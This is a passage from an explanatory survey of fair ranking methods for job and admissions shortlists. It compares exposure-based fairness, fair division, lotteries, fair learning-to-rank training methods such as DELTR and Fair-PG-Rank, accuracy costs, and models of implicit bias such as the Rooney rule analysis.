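Even in the right kind of search, a candidate gains little from being seen by an employer who doesn't want them. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, observe that a site could satisfy an exposure constraint while showing mostly men for well-paid jobs and mostly women for badly paid ones. They instead measure impact, which in their main version is the expected number of employers who see a candidate and find them suitable.

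In their example, two employers each look only at the first of two candidates.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with employer 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Score with employer 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Impact if exposure is proportional to merit | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Impact of a random order | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Impact of fair division | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The candidates' total scores are 1.3 and 0.7, so an exposure rule gives candidate 1 all of employer 1's attention and 30% of employer 2's. Candidate 2 would be better off if the site tossed a coin for each employer. Candidate 2 would also be better off in candidate 1's places, with an impact of 0.42.

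Saito and Joachims borrow two requirements from the theory of fair division, which studies how to split goods among people who value them differently. No candidate should prefer another's places to their own or do worse than in a random order. To meet these requirements, the method maximizes the product of all candidates' impacts, known as Nash social welfare. The product is zero if any candidate has no impact, so the method can't leave anyone out completely. In the example, each candidate comes first for one employer. Total impact, which is also the employers' utility, is 1.20, compared with 1.23 under the exposure rule and 1.30 if candidate 1 always comes first.

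The guarantees are exact when only the first place counts. Otherwise they are approximate and depend on every candidate having enough rivals with nearly the same scores. In simulations with 100 users and 50 ranked items, when the popularity bias was strongest, the exposure rule left 40% of the items more than 10% worse off than a random order would. Fair division left none that badly off.

Fair division depends on employers wanting different people. With a single employer, any applicant with less exposure than another would gain by trading places, so the only policy without envy gives all ten applicants the same exposure whatever their scores. The method therefore suits a job platform much better than one company's applicant list.

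### Which attention curve?

All of these methods require an estimate of how much attention each position in the ranking gets. The policy that gives B 89% of A's exposure under the logarithmic curve gives B only 75% if attention halves at each position.

In *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019) criticize the logarithmic curve for flattening too soon. In a list of 1,000 results, it gives the first place only about ten times as much attention as the last. They tested a steeper family of curves on 672 lists from a dating site. With the steepest curves, more lists gave Black users too little attention than too much. When they assumed that people looked at 30% to 45% of the profiles, more lists gave Black users too much attention than too little.

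Their findings on a résumé search engine were less sensitive to the choice of curve. In 8% of the 412 lists they examined, each with at least 100 candidates, no curve in the family gave women and men attention roughly in line with their numbers. Under every curve they considered realistic for recruiters, women got too little attention more often than men did. A result can therefore support a conclusion about a system even when the right curve is uncertain, if it holds across all the plausible curves.

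A platform can also measure attention by tracking users' eyes, or by swapping results between positions and comparing the clicks. This is easier for a site with thousands of searches than for an employer with one vacancy. Even a well-measured attention curve may be wrong if it is based only on position. A recruiter who finds three good candidates near the top may stop reading, so the attention the tenth candidate gets depends on who is ranked above them.

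The attention a result gets also depends on the results around it. Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke (2022), in *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation*, consider results that stand out, such as an academic paper with far more citations than those around it, and so attract more attention than their position predicts. The same table of probabilities can often be split into rankings in several ways, and their method, FELIX, looks for a split that mostly avoids lists in which something stands out. In their tests, it greatly reduced the number of such lists without making the policy less fair or less useful.

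### What a score of 0.8 means

Giving exposure in proportion to merit requires scores whose ratios are meaningful, so that a group whose average score is 89% of another's is 89% as good. Subtracting 0.6 from every score in the ten-applicant example leaves the order of the applicants and the gaps between their scores unchanged, but it lowers B's average from 89% to 65% of A's. Ranking by score, which gives B 64% of A's exposure, then looks almost perfectly fair.

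Singh and Joachims use shares of employers as scores, so a score of zero means no employers and a score twice as high means twice the share. A model's raw output may not be interpretable in this way. Saito and Joachims ask why, even with good scores, exposure should be proportional to merit rather than, say, merit squared. They find no principled answer in the earlier work.

Biased scores are another problem because a group that the model underrates also appears to deserve less attention. Biega and colleagues suggest giving everybody equal attention if the scores are suspect and nobody can correct them. Under fair division, if the model underrates someone by the same percentage with every employer, the product of impacts shrinks by that percentage under every policy, so the best policy doesn't change. The best policy can change if the model underrates people only for the best jobs.

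### Is it fair to draw lots?

A policy can be fair on average even if many of its lists aren't. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (2021) describes this as the difference between fairness before the draw (ex ante) and fairness of the result (ex post). In the mixture that opened this section, 65% of searches still show the score order, with one B in the top five.

Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues note in *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (2023) that when a random policy meets a group's target only on average, the number of group members in the top k typically varies by about the square root of k, or about three people on a page of ten. Their algorithm keeps each person's chance of reaching a given page but draws only lists that meet the group limits. In their tests it lost at most 6% of utility compared with earlier methods. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022)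 does something similar using only the candidates' order, which helps if their scores are unreliable.

A lottery may be unnecessary if the only aim is to give a group a certain share of exposure. The fixed order A B A B A A B A B A also gives B 89% of A's exposure, and its NDCG matches that of the best random policy to three decimal places. A fixed list can't always come this close, especially in a small pool, and finding the best one takes more computation as the pool grows. But an employer with ten applicants could check all 210 arrangements of the two groups.

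The stronger case for lotteries concerns individuals. A fixed list always puts the same person first, however small their lead. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, base their argument on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is something a person is owed in fairness. When several people have claims to one job, giving it to the person with the strongest claim overrides the others. Broome proposes a lottery that gives people with stronger claims better odds. Those who lose still had a chance, which he calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of their claim.

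An applicant may reasonably reply that a chance which came to nothing is worth nothing. In a single hiring round the site may draw only one list, and no later draw makes up for it. The best-qualified person can also lose a job to luck, and the odds depend on the same scores as before. If each applicant's chance of being picked first were proportional to their score, the best of the ten would have an 11% chance and the weakest 8%. Few employers would accept that unless they thought the scores told them very little. (Jain and colleagues also argue for lotteries on the ground that scores are more uncertain for some people than for others.)

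Their argument is more persuasive when many employers use the same scores. They cite a report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use one hiring-software vendor, HireVue. If ten employers rank the same ten people by identical scores and each interviews the top five, the same five people get every interview and the others get none. If each employer instead drew five names independently at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews would be about 1 in 1,000. But if a vendor drew one random order and sent it to every client, the same five people would still miss every interview.

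## How can a ranking model be trained to be fair?

Fair training penalizes a model for unfair rankings as well as inaccurate ones.

Learning to rank is the branch of machine learning that produces ranking models. The training data consist of past searches, each with a list of candidates, some facts about each one, and a judgment of how relevant each one was, such as whether the employer invited them to an interview. The model turns the facts into a score, and the candidates are sorted by score. A loss function measures how far the resulting ranking is from the judgments, and the training software repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights to reduce the loss. Sorting makes it hard to find these changes, because most small changes to the weights leave the order the same while others abruptly swap two candidates, so the loss has no smooth slope to follow. Fair training methods differ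 largely in how they solve this problem.

### A penalty on first place

Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, introduced a method called DELTR. It replaces the sorted order with each candidate's chance of coming first, which changes smoothly with the scores:

chance of i = exp(score of i) / the sum of exp(score) over all candidates

If B is the protected group, the loss is

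loss = ranking error + γ × max(0, exposure(A) − exposure(B))²

The ranking error compares each candidate's predicted chance of coming first with the chance implied by the training judgments. A group's exposure is its members' average chance of coming first, multiplied by the attention that first place gets. The fairness penalty applies only when group B has less exposure than group A, and the designer chooses its weight, γ.

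An applicant's chance of coming first is a poor measure of exposure across the whole list. If a model gave the ten applicants the relevance scores used earlier, B's average chance of coming first would be 91% of A's, which leaves little for DELTR to correct. The penalty before weighting would be about 0.0001, which helps explain why its weight, γ, ranged from 3,000 to 50 million in the experiments. But DELTR produces the list by sorting applicants by score, and that gives B only 64% of A's exposure.

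One of the three datasets in those experiments came from World Wide Web Consortium mailing lists, and the task was to find experts on a topic. The researchers deliberately biased the training lists by placing all male experts above all female experts, and all male non-experts above all female non-experts. A standard model given each person's gender put every woman at the bottom. Removing gender from the data solved the problem, and DELTR with a large γ came close to that result.

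Removing the group label backfired with engineering students. Public-school students tended to get better university grades than private-school students with the same test scores, so a model trained without the type of school underrated them. DELTR did well in both cases, which is useful because a developer may not know in advance which kind of bias the data contain.

Zehlike and colleagues also report that DELTR generally beat re-ranking with FA\*IR. But the comparison put re-ranking at a disadvantage, because they applied FA\*IR to the output of the model that used the group label, which in some cases had put every woman or every Black student last. They didn't try re-ranking the output of the model without the label.

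### Learning from sampled rankings

Singh and Joachims extended the idea to the whole list in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*. Their method, Fair-PG-Rank, trains a ranking policy by trial and error:

1. Take one search from the training data and compute the model's score for each candidate.
2. Draw several complete rankings (10 or 25 in the experiments). First place goes to a candidate drawn at random with the chances that DELTR uses, second place to one drawn in the same way from those who remain, and so on. Statisticians call this a Plackett-Luce model.
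3. Calculate each sampled ranking's utility, such as its NDCG, and the exposure it gives each group.
4. Adjust the model's weights so that rankings with above-average results become more likely and the others less likely.
5. Repeat with other searches until the results on separate validation data stop improving.

The adjustment in step 4 is called a policy gradient. Training aims to maximize utility − λ × unfairness, where λ is the weight on fairness. The slope of the utility part is the average, over the sampled rankings, of

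(utility of the ranking − average utility) × slope of log(probability of the ranking)

The software only has to calculate the slope of each ranking's probability, which changes smoothly with the scores, and never the slope of the sorting step. It handles the unfairness part the same way, with group exposure in place of utility.

If A is the group with the higher average merit, the penalty is

unfairness = max(0, exposure(A) / merit(A) − exposure(B) / merit(B))

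For the ten applicants in score order, this is 0.17. The penalty applies only if the group with more merit gets more than its proportional share, so it doesn't require a proportional split when the other group's merit is so low that no ranking could achieve one.

Training can also control how random the policy is. With the original relevance scores, the best of the ten applicants has an 11% chance of being ranked first. Multiplying all the scores by 20 raises this chance to 39%, and multiplying them by 100 raises it to 95%.

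With λ set to zero, the method reached an NDCG of 0.771 on Yahoo web search data, compared with 0.759 for an older linear method and 0.790 for boosted decision trees. Training by sampling can therefore produce a reasonably accurate model.

The main evidence for fair training comes from a simulation with 100 searches of ten candidates each. A candidate's true relevance was the sum of two features, but the researchers set the second feature to zero for everyone in the minority group. As the weight on fairness (λ) rose, Fair-PG-Rank learned to rely less on the corrupted feature, and its rankings became fairer. Singh and Joachims also tried re-ranking, using an ordinary regression to estimate relevance and their earlier linear programme to correct the exposure. These rankings became less fair as λ rose, because the linear programme used the underestimates as its measure of merit. DELTR had little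 effect.

This result depends on the simulation's relevance judgments being correct. Only a feature was wrong, so training could detect that it was misleading about one group. If the judgments themselves are prejudiced, Fair-PG-Rank will train the model toward the wrong exposure. DELTR's penalty doesn't use the judgments, but it pushes toward equal exposure regardless of merit.

Later work made the approach more practical. *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* (2019) adapts it to biased and noisy feedback, and *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* (2021) calculates the slope with less computation.

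### An optimizer inside the model

A fairness penalty averaged over the training data can be small even if the rankings for some searches are very unfair. One solution is to end the model with a fair-ranking optimizer that runs for every search, and to train the earlier stages to supply the scores it needs. An earlier system, SPOFR, did this with a linear programme, but it was slow for long lists, and its constraints were often impossible to satisfy with more than two groups.

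Dinh, Kotary and Fioretto (2024), in *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages*, replaced the constraints with a reward. Their system, SOFaiR, chooses the policy that maximizes

(1 − λ) × expected utility + λ × weighted average of the groups' exposures

The weighted average gives the most weight to the group with the least exposure. If the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, ranking the ten applicants by score gives group exposures of 0.34 and 0.53, for an average of 0.39. Equal exposure would raise the average to 0.45. Because the average is a reward rather than a constraint, the optimization problem always has a solution, however many groups there are.

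The method finds the policy by sorting the candidates repeatedly. Each round adjusts their scores according to how much exposure their groups have so far, sorts everyone by the adjusted scores, and adds the resulting order to a weighted mixture. The system can draw a ranking directly from this mixture, so it doesn't have to decompose a table of probabilities.

Training must also account for how errors in the predicted scores affect the final policy. Regret measures this effect. It is the difference, judged by true relevance, between the best possible result and the result of the policy chosen with the predicted scores. Regret can jump when a score changes, so the researchers minimize an upper bound on it. They find the direction of each adjustment by comparing two of the optimizer's solutions, one of which they compute before training starts.

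Dinh and colleagues tested SOFaiR on web search data from Microsoft and Yahoo, with lists of 20 to 100 documents. They compared it with DELTR, SPOFR and a policy-gradient method like Fair-PG-Rank. DELTR and the policy-gradient method gave useful rankings but had much larger exposure gaps than SOFaiR and SPOFR, which have built-in optimizers. SOFaiR was about as fair as SPOFR and more than ten times faster on long lists. It also handled three to seven groups, while SPOFR found no solution for most of the fairness levels in that setting. Beyond a certain point, raising λ lowered SOFaiR's utility without making its rankings fairer.

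The groups in these tests were web pages divided by attributes such as a quality score, so the results are better evidence about computation than about hiring. SOFaiR also combines training with re-ranking, because its optimizer still reorders the candidates in every search, which requires their group labels.

### Counting only the top-k

All these penalties cover the full list or first place alone, but a recruiter who interviews from the top k candidates needs fairness within that group. In *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) count a candidate's exposure only if the candidate is in the top k. Their method, KSO-RED, keeps a running estimate of the score just below the cut-off. It replaces the hard boundary with a smooth curve, so a candidate counts for more as their score rises past the estimate. The penalty is the squared difference between the groups'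 average exposures.

The tests used film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix, with groups such as horror films and films made before 1990. The table shows one set of results, with NDCG followed by the exposure gap in each cell. A smaller gap is fairer.

| Training method | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 0.577 / 0.0139 | 0.591 / 0.0069 | 0.597 / 0.0034 |
| KSO-RED | 0.572 / 0.0095 | 0.585 / 0.0042 | 0.590 / 0.0012 |
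| Same approach, penalty on whole list | 0.574 / 0.0103 | 0.589 / 0.0063 | 0.595 / 0.0012 |
| DELTR | 0.545 / 0.0114 | 0.566 / 0.0042 | 0.559 / 0.0008 |

KSO-RED cut the gap in the top 50 by about a third and lowered accuracy, measured by NDCG, by 0.005. A version that applied the fairness penalty to the whole list did almost as well, so most of the improvement came from the penalty itself and not from targeting the top k. Targeting helped more in the top 100 but not at all in the top 200, where DELTR had a smaller gap but lower accuracy. All the differences in NDCG are smaller than the reported standard deviations of about 0.05.

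Even the shortest cut-off, 50, is long for a shortlist. Like DELTR, KSO-RED also measures exposure by the chance of being ranked first, so it improves on whose exposure counts but doesn't model how attention falls from one rank to the next.

### Can a score do the whole job?

DELTR, Fair-PG-Rank and KSO-RED all give each candidate a score without considering who else is in the search. In June 2026, Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026), in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, proved that such a model can't reach every achievable trade-off between utility and fairness, even with unlimited training data. (This is Shubham Singh, not the Ashudeep Singh who worked with Joachims.)

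A model that gives each candidate a fixed score can't always rank fairly, because fairness depends on the mix of candidates. Suppose ten candidates are equally relevant and the model scores everyone in group A slightly above everyone in group B. With three A's and seven B's, the average exposure of the two groups differs by 0.37, and putting the B's first would reduce the difference to 0.22. With seven A's and three B's, it is better to put the A's first. Fixed scores can't produce both orders, and they can't alternate the groups, which would be better still.

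The proof also covers scores with a random element, such as the Plackett-Luce model. But Singh and colleagues measure the unfairness of each list separately and then average the results, whereas Fair-PG-Rank averages exposure over many lists before comparing the groups. The difference matters a great deal in their example. If a Plackett-Luce model gives all ten candidates the same score, everyone has the same expected exposure, so the policy is perfectly fair by Fair-PG-Rank's measure.

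The limit doesn't go away completely, however. If the pool contains only the best A (0.95) and the best B (0.88) from the ten-applicant example, B has to come first 42% of the time for exposure to be proportional to merit. In the full pool of ten, the best policy puts B first only 19% of the time. The same Plackett-Luce model can't produce the best policy for both pools, because the chance that it ranks one person above another depends only on their two scores.

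The experiments are less convincing than the proof. In a synthetic test small enough to check every possible order, the trained Plackett-Luce model did no better than the best fixed scores, and both fell short of the optimum. Beam search, a re-ranking method that builds several partial lists at once and keeps the most promising, came much closer. It also did better on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk scores, but there it used relevance estimates from boosted decision trees, while the trained model was linear. On film ratings, beam search beat the trained model only when it used boosted trees, not when both were linear. So some of its advantage may have come from better relevance estimates. The German Credit data are better evidence for re-ranking, because the re-ranking methods did well there with a simple logistic regression.

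Another test measured fairness averaged across searches, using a linear programme that was supposed to find the best possible trade-off. In two of the 11 settings, the fixed scores beat the programme's solution (for example, 11.98 against 11.89). This couldn't happen if the programme had worked properly, so that part of the argument needs checking.

None of this applies to SOFaiR in the same way, because its optimizer considers all the candidates in a search together. The proof also wouldn't cover a model that considered the whole pool when scoring each person.

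### Training or re-ranking?

Re-ranking adapts more easily to a new target share than training does. Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues (2020), in *FAIRSEARCH*, built both FA\*IR and DELTR into Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine. Their FA\*IR plug-in takes the target share as a setting in each search request, so an employer can change it from one search to the next. Developers have to train a DELTR model separately and upload it. The weights γ and λ aren't target shares, so a developer who wants women to hold 40% of the top ten places has to train models with different weights and check the rankings each one produces. SOFaiR falls in between because developers can change the optimizer's weight without retraining, but the model still uses scores it learned under the old weight.

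Re-ranking also makes model updates easier, since it works with any scoring model. A developer who replaces a model trained to be fair has to repeat that training and check the results again. Even an unchanged model may become less fair when the mix of applicants changes.

Reserved places are also easier for an outsider to check. Anyone who knows the candidates' groups and the target can count the places in a single list. A model trained to be fair doesn't guarantee any group a particular share of places, so an outsider would need the results of many searches, or access to the model, to tell whether it is working as intended. The same is true of re-ranking by lottery, which also guarantees fairness only on average.

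Unlike re-ranking, training can improve the scores themselves. If a model underrates one group because of a misleading feature, reserving places for that group leaves the order within it unchanged, so the wrong members may still get those places. Training can reduce the model's reliance on that feature if the judgments it learns from are sound. A developer can also do both, training the model to score people more accurately and then re-ranking them to meet a target share.

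## How much accuracy does a fair ranking cost?

A fair ranking loses very little accuracy by the usual measure, NDCG. DetGreedy, the LinkedIn method that holds each group to its target share at every depth of the list, lowers the NDCG of the ten-applicant ranking from 1 to 0.9988. The average score of the top five falls more noticeably, from 0.902 to 0.890, because a B applicant with 0.80 displaces an A applicant with 0.86, who loses an interview.

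These figures all depend on the scores being correct. If the scores for B are wrong, the same reordering may reduce accuracy less than it appears to, or even improve the shortlist.

### Why NDCG looks reassuring

To four decimal places, DetGreedy's correction in B's favour has the same NDCG as ranking every B applicant below the A's. Both values are high partly because even the weakest of the ten applicants scores 0.70. The worst possible order still gets 0.93, so DetGreedy loses about 2% of the achievable range. NDCG also depends on the zero point of the scores. Subtracting 0.6 from every score lowers DetGreedy's NDCG to 0.9961, more than tripling the loss. With the original scores, its NDCG is 0.991 when only the top five places are counted.

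Accuracy losses are even harder to see in NDCG when the list is long. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) proves that with the usual logarithmic discount, NDCG approaches 1 for every ranking method as the number of items grows. The discount falls so slowly that in a list of 1,000, the first ten places carry less than 4% of the total weight. The paper also proves that NDCG can still consistently pick the better of two substantially different methods. NDCG is therefore a reasonable way to compare rankings of the same list, but a value of 0.99 doesn't show on its own that a fairness correction lost little accuracy.

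### What the experiments found

Zehlike and colleagues tested FA\*IR, which reserves places only when a group's share is too low to attribute to chance. They ranked people from four datasets by an existing score, re-ranked them, and reported the harm to individuals alongside NDCG. The table shows five of the ten settings. The score gap is the largest amount by which anyone outscored a person ranked above them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how many places the higher-scoring person lost.

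| People ranked | Protected group's share, before and after | NDCG | Largest score gap | Places lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,500 US college applicants by SAT score | Women, 49% to 57% | 0.9996 | 0.02 | 365 |
| 1,000 defendants with the lowest predicted risk of reoffending | Black, 25% to 46% | 0.9858 | 0.20 | 319 |
| The same | Men, 73% to 77% | 1.0000 | 0.12 | 161 |
| Top 100 people by German credit rating | Under 35, 24% to 50% | 0.9913 | 0.11 | 30 |
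| The same | Under 25, 9% to 15% | 0.9983 | 0.04 | 7 |

In the third row, NDCG is 1 to four decimal places even though one person fell 161 positions. In the SAT row, the fall of 365 positions looks worse than it was, because that applicant had outscored someone ranked above them by only about 40 points out of 2,400. The 1,500 applicants came from a pool of 1.6 million, so many had nearly the same score. The second row shows a real loss of accuracy by any measure, because scores differed widely between the groups and the 50% target was twice the share of Black defendants in the original list.

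In four of the other five settings, including all three job searches on XING, FA\*IR changed nothing because the lists already passed its test.

Geyik and colleagues at LinkedIn used simulated candidates instead. For each number of groups from two to ten, they ran a million ranking tasks, ten with each of 100,000 random sets of target shares. Every group had 100 candidates with scores drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each algorithm produced a list of 100. DetGreedy had clearly the highest NDCG of the four fair methods, partly because with four or more groups it sometimes fell short of a group's minimum that the other three met.

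The simulation is harsh in one respect, because it set targets at random, regardless of the makeup of the pool. With two groups of 100 and a target of 90% for one of them, a list of 100 has to include 90 of that group's candidates, even those with low scores. The average score drops from 0.75 to about 0.59, and NDCG drops to about 0.84. A 50% target, which matches the pool, barely lowers either measure. LinkedIn's deployed system takes its target from the pool, so its results should usually be closer to the second case. The simulation is also lenient, because all groups had the same average score. In practice the groups' scores may differ, and that is usually why somebody wants to correct the ranking.

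### What makes the cost grow

Small changes to the ten-applicant example show how much the cost depends on the circumstances.

| Situation | Average score, by score | Average score, with reserved places | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, top five | 0.902 | 0.890 | 0.012 |
| B's scores are all 0.30 lower | 0.894 | 0.770 | 0.124 |
| B's target is 60% instead of 40% | 0.902 | 0.858 | 0.044 |
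| One of the two B's must be a woman, and the best woman in B scores 0.74 | 0.902 | 0.878 | 0.024 |
| The recruiter interviews seven people instead of five | 0.879 | 0.879 | 0 |

Accuracy falls most when the groups' scores are far apart. It also falls steadily as the target gets stricter, because each extra place goes to a lower scorer. Adding a requirement for a smaller group, such as women in B, can lower the best attainable average but can't raise it. LinkedIn's simulations don't isolate this effect, since every extra group brought another 100 candidates to compete for the same 100 places. Finally, more accuracy is lost on a short list because the displaced candidate drops off it. DetGreedy and the score order have the same seven people in their first seven places, so a recruiter who reads that far sees the same candidates in either ranking.

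The loss has no general limit. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) proves that under a rule enforcing equality between groups, a single round of selection can lose almost all of its value in the worst case. This is consistent with the small losses in the experiments, which used particular datasets and, in FA\*IR's case, a fairly tolerant rule.

The algorithm can also cause part of the measured loss of accuracy. Singh and colleagues compared greedy re-ranking, which fills one place at a time, with the best possible order. The greedy method came close when accuracy had more weight than fairness, but did worse when fairness had most of the weight, because an early choice could rule out a better list. In the XING search for market research analysts, the list already met the target, so FA\*IR left it unchanged. A rival method, which adjusts the protected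 group's scores to match the other group's, lowered the list's NDCG to 0.942.

### If the scores understate one group

A lower average score may not mean a weaker shortlist if the ranker underrates everyone in group B. If B's scores are 7% too low, the B applicant with 0.80 is as good as the displaced A applicant with 0.86. If they are 10% too low, the true average of DetGreedy's top five is 0.927, compared with 0.922 for the top five in score order. The reordering then improves the shortlist, even though it looks worse on every measure based on the observed scores.

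The Rooney rule, which the National Football League adopted in 2002, has prompted the same argument. It required teams looking for a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate, and many companies have copied it for other jobs. The league raised the minimum to two in 2020, according to *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2020). Supporters say the rule counteracts bias, while critics warn it leads to poorer selections.

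Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, worked out when each side is right. In their model, group B has r applicants for every applicant from group A. True potential follows the same power law in both groups, with a share t^−(1 + δ) of people having potential of at least t. A small δ means that a few people are far better than the rest. A committee judges applicants from group A accurately but divides the potential of everyone in group B by a bias factor, β, and then picks the finalists who look best. If all the finalists are from group A, the rule replaces the lowest-ranked one with the best applicant from group B.

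The simplest case has two finalists and a committee so biased that it always prefers an A. Call the expected potential of the best A z. The second-best A then has an expected potential of z × δ/(1 + δ), and the best B has z × r^(1/(1 + δ)). The rule swaps the second-best A for the best B, so it raises expected quality if and only if

r > (δ / (1 + δ))^(1 + δ)

With δ = 1, the rule helps this committee only if there is more than one B for every four A's. The right-hand side never exceeds about 0.37, so the rule helps for any δ if B makes up at least 27% of the applicants. When δ is very small, the rule helps even if B is tiny, because the best person in a small group can then easily surpass the second-best person in a large one.

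When the bias is limited, the committee passes over the best B only if that person is less than β times as good as the second-best A. Often it is right to do so. To write the general condition for two finalists, let s = δ/(1 + δ) and c = r × β^−(1 + δ). In a large pool, the rule raises expected quality if and only if φ > 1, where

φ = r^(1/(1 + δ)) × [1 − (1 + 1/c)^−s × (1 + s/(1 + c))] / [s × (1 + c)^−(1 + s)]

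This is the expected potential of the person the rule brings in divided by that of the person it removes, counting only the cases in which it changes the outcome. It rises with β, so for each r and δ the rule either never helps or helps above a certain level of bias. With δ = 1, the levels are:

| B's share of applicants | Bias factor above which the rule helps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.85 |
| 40% | 2.25 |
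| 23% | 8.9 |
| 20% or less | Never |

These thresholds are high. A bias factor of 2.25 means the committee credits B applicants with only 44% of their potential. But the thresholds depend on the distribution of potential. With δ = 3, which makes exceptional people rarer, the threshold for a 40% share falls to 1.5. If the rule helps with a given number of finalists, it also helps with any larger number.

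On a scale with a maximum, such as a percentile, the rule helps with much less bias. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that with two finalists, groups of equal size and enough applicants, it helps under any bias that keeps even the best possible B's score below the maximum. In a large pool, the best A's all score close to the maximum, so without the rule the committee almost never picks a B, even though the best B is usually better than the second-best A.

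### Minimums for a whole ranking

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, extended the argument from a few finalists to an ordered list. They proved that for any set of candidates, there are minimum counts for each group at each depth of the list that restore the best true ranking. The bias lowers everybody's score in a group by the same percentage, so it distorts only how the groups interleave, which the minimums correct, and leaves the order within each group unchanged. In the version for overlapping groups, biases multiply, so a Black woman may face both a racial and a gender penalty. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) examines this case and argues for constraints on the intersections of groups.

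Choosing the exact minimums, however, requires already knowing the true ranking. If both groups' true merit comes from the same distribution, the expected share of B's in every top-k of the true ranking equals their share of the pool. Celis and colleagues therefore propose a simpler rule that uses that share as the minimum at every depth, which is essentially the floor DetGreedy uses. For merit spread evenly between 0 and 1, they proved that this rule recovers nearly all of the true quality in a long list, whatever the size of the bias, so nobody has to estimate the bias in the scores.

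They also tested the idea with results from the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), which about 385,000 students took. In each of 5,000 trials per setting, they drew 1,000 applicants, treated the exam scores as true merit, scaled down the women's scores by a half or three quarters to simulate bias, and selected 100 people. Requiring a minimum share of women among those selected raised the group's true merit, as long as the minimum didn't exceed women's share of the applicants. With no bias, the requirement did little harm unless it was very strict.

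A second experiment with the same exam shows that the results depend heavily on the assumption of equal distributions. Women averaged 21 points and men 31. Celis and colleagues supposed that the exam understated women's ability, and raised the women's scores until the averages matched. They then simulated filling 10,000 places. A minimum of 11% to 19% women improved the average quality of those admitted, and 15% improved it most. A minimum of 25%, about women's share of the candidates, lowered quality, because even with equal averages the men's scores were more spread out and more men scored at the very top. Celis and colleagues acknowledge that if the original scores were right, any scheme that admits more women lowers the average.

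### When the model knows less about one group

A ranking can also disadvantage a group without underrating it. Suppose a college has 500 places and 12,000 applicants, and a model estimates each person's chance of being qualified. There is plenty of data on the 10,000 majority applicants, and the model gives 1,000 of them a 90% chance and the rest 1%. There is little data on the 2,000 minority applicants, so the model gives each of them 10%. All of these estimates may be right on average. But if staff read the applications in order of probability and admit each qualified applicant, they fill the class after about 556 applications, all from the majority. They never look at the minority applicants, 200 of whom are probably qualified.

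Rastogi and Joachims (2024), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, who devised this example, propose that at every depth the ranking should have reached the same fraction of each group's qualified people:

expected qualified A's in the top k / expected qualified A's in the pool = the same ratio for B

A group's expected number of qualified people is the sum of its members' probabilities. A random order would meet this condition on average, but it would waste most of the reviewers' time. The proposed method keeps the best candidates near the top:

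1. Sort each group by probability.
2. For the next place, calculate the gap between the two fractions if it went to the best remaining A, and again if it went to the best remaining B.
3. Choose whichever candidate leaves the smaller gap, and repeat.

The paper's smaller example has 17 people in group A and eight in group B. The expected number of qualified people is four in each group, but the model can identify them only in group A. The three rankings below differ in the expected number of qualified people in the first four places.

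| Ranking | Qualified A's | Qualified B's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By probability | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Places in proportion to group size | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Equal fractions of the qualified | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Reserving places by group size is not enough here because group B is small and the model's estimates for it are uncertain. For the ten job applicants, with their scores read as probabilities, the new method picks the same top five as DetGreedy. The model's estimates are about equally certain for both groups in that example, so there is little extra to correct.

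Here, unlike in the earlier examples, the drawback is extra reading for the reviewers. Unqualified people don't get in, because a person reviews every file. In the college example, filling 500 places with equal fractions means accepting about 416 majority and 84 minority applicants, and staff would have to read roughly 1,300 files instead of 556.

The method lost less accuracy in the paper's simulations with about 30 people per group. When the model was much less certain about one group, the method kept 86% of the advantage that sorting by probability has over a random order. When the difference in certainty was small, it kept more than 99%. It was also by far the fairest method tested, but fairness was measured by the gap it is designed to minimize. Using census data from Alabama, the researchers also ranked Black and white people by their predicted chance of earning over $50,000. The gap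 stayed close to zero even when they checked it against actual incomes.

The method assumes that the probabilities are right on average within each group and that reviewers recognize every qualified person they see. Prejudiced reviewers would break both assumptions. A model trained on their past decisions would estimate that too few B's are qualified, and the method would reproduce that proportion.

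### Why the scores can't settle it

An employer who looks only at the ten applicants' scores can't tell whether group B's lower average is accurate, the result of bias, or accurate but based on less information about each applicant. Reserving places for B weakens the shortlist in the first case and can strengthen it in the second. In the third, the employer needs to review more applicants from B before deciding.

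More data of the same kind doesn't help. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a committee that halves the potential of every B candidate produces the same scores as an unbiased committee facing B candidates who really are half as good. Their paper includes a method for estimating bias from past hiring, but it assumes that the groups are equal. Suppose group B makes up 40% of the applicants each year and gets two of the ten jobs filled over a decade, instead of the expected four. The method then estimates a bias factor of 1.63 if δ is 1 and 1.28 if δ is 3. In both cases it attributes the whole shortfall to bias, and it can't detect any other cause.

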